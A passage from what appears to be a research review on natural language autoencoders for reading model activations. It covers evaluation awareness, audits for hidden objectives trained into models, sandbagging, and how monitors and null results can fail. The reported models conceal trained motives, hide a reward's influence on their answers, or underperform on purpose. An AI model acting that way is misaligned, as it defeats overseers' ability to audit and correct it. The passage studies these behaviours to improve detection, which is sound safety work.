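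Because nobody can check these results against what the model really believed, the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief ought to change. The measure was higher on tests than in ordinary use. Steering the model towards awareness raised it on all six evaluations tried, and steering the model away lowered it. More realistic versions of the prompts lowered it or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

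Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have passed the same three tests. They are right that the tests don't establish that the model believed it was being evaluated, but the tests do show that its activations differ between evaluations and ordinary use in some way the model didn't put into words.

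Another experiment tested whether editing a description could change behaviour. The system prompt revealed a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised, passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two vectors. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, so the edited information can influence the choice. But small changes to the prompt also altered the choice, which makes this behaviour a weak basis for general claims.

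### How far to trust the descriptions

Many of the descriptions contain false statements about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at several tokens and confirm their findings by other methods.

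A natural language autoencoder can get a good reconstruction score even when its descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one for Qwen2.5-7B that was first trained on deliberately false summaries. Its final score was 0.68, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An autoencoder that started with ordinary summaries scored 0.70, but its descriptions were also unreliable. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

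*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will understand the descriptions correctly. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead readers.

Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help a language model tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two claims. On a scale from 0% (no better than with shuffled evidence) to 100% (perfect), the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while the conversation itself scored 92–100%.

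Descriptions would be more valuable for facts that can't be determined from the conversation, so Denamganaï also tested whether they reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) got better results in some of the tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written and a writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions have helped a weak forecaster, but may add little for a strong one.

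### Audits with different access

In an auditing game, investigators try to discover a behaviour or aim that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this hidden objective.

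Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents a version of the same task, which was to find a model's hidden motive. The model had learned from invented research papers and other documents that reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal the reason. Success in earlier work had depended on access to the training data. Without that data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12–15% of audits, and agents with other tools did so in fewer than 3%.

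When agents could search the first-stage training data, which included the invented documents, searching worked well and the autoencoder gave no further benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause.

AuditBench compares tools for finding hidden behaviours across 56 models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests. An agent that could only converse with the model found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best tools raised the success rate to 51.6–58.0% without access to activations. They used a second model to generate many inputs, such as the opening words of an answer or a piece of raw text to continue.

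The value of tools that read or change activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. These tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models with the stronger kind.

An extra tool can't remove information that was available without it, so these losses must come from how the agents used the tools. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. AuditBench measures what one agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, achieved with each kind of access, and a more skilled investigator might achieve more.

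Black-box methods can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Discovering a behaviour also does not show that an internal quantity is needed for it. An agent can learn through conversation that a model favours Russia without learning anything about how the model does so.

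### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

Suppose auditors discover a hidden motive in 15% of the models that have one and never report one that doesn't exist. If the chance of a hidden motive was 50% before the audit, finding one raises it to 100%, but failing to find one lowers it only to 46% (0.425/0.925). Ten independent failures would lower it to 16%, but ten audits with the same tool aren't independent because they share its blind spots.

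This asymmetry depends on false alarms being rare. If the auditors also reported a motive in 15% of the models without one, neither finding a motive nor failing to find one would be evidence about whether a model had one. A single detail in a natural language autoencoder's description is therefore weak evidence even when it is positive.

Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why a description might omit useful information. The activation may not contain it, training may not reward the verbaliser for including it, or the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet. Only the first would count against the hypothesised quantity. They found signs that the reward matters. The descriptions got better at identifying mathematical techniques and the periods of books early in training, then got worse while reconstruction kept improving.

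The information may also be in another layer. For six models trained to keep a word secret, the verbaliser revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer the verbaliser had been trained on. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't produce the reward-model terms that had exposed the motive. An ablation that has no effect is similarly weak evidence when most of the network can't be observed, because a backup in the unobserved part may have taken over.

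Researchers can make a null result more informative by planting the quantity in a model and measuring how often their method finds it. Bazzani and Mossing do this by injecting 58 known concepts into activations. If a method finds the planted quantity 95% of the time and gives no false alarms, then failing to find a quantity that had a 50% chance of being present lowers that chance to about 5%. But planted quantities may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may apply to their own models, because narrow training can leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops in other ways.

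### Using an open model in place of a closed one

Researchers who can't inspect the internals of a closed model may experiment on an open one instead. Šekrst and Geld compare the similar practice of studying a simplified copy of a network to biologists' use of model organisms. In both cases, the conclusion depends on a similarity between the substitute and the original that researchers seldom test.

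Investigators can use an open model to show that a mechanism is possible and to find a forecasting rule, which they can test on the closed model's answers. Claims about causes are harder to transfer to the closed model, because two models can give the same answers and still respond differently to an intervention, as the two versions of the painkiller model do.

An inference from an open model to a closed one is stronger if the two share a base model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders transfer well between versions of a model with different further training, though they didn't study this carefully. The inference is also stronger if both models react in the same way to changes in the prompt, which investigators can test even on a closed model. Agreement among several unrelated open models helps too, because some patterns, such as layers that partly cancel each other's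 additions, appear in only some model families.

The closed model must also meet the conditions of the original test. Bazzani and Mossing's test of hidden knowledge works only if the model can't reliably report the facts from the text. This is true of Qwen3-8B but not of Opus 4.8. Their test of misleading hints is easier to transfer because the model only has to follow such hints sometimes.

Investigators can give a closed model's transcript to an open model and read the open model's activations. This measures how the open model processes the transcript, which may help forecast what the closed model will do next. However, steering the open model does not test what caused the closed model's behaviour.
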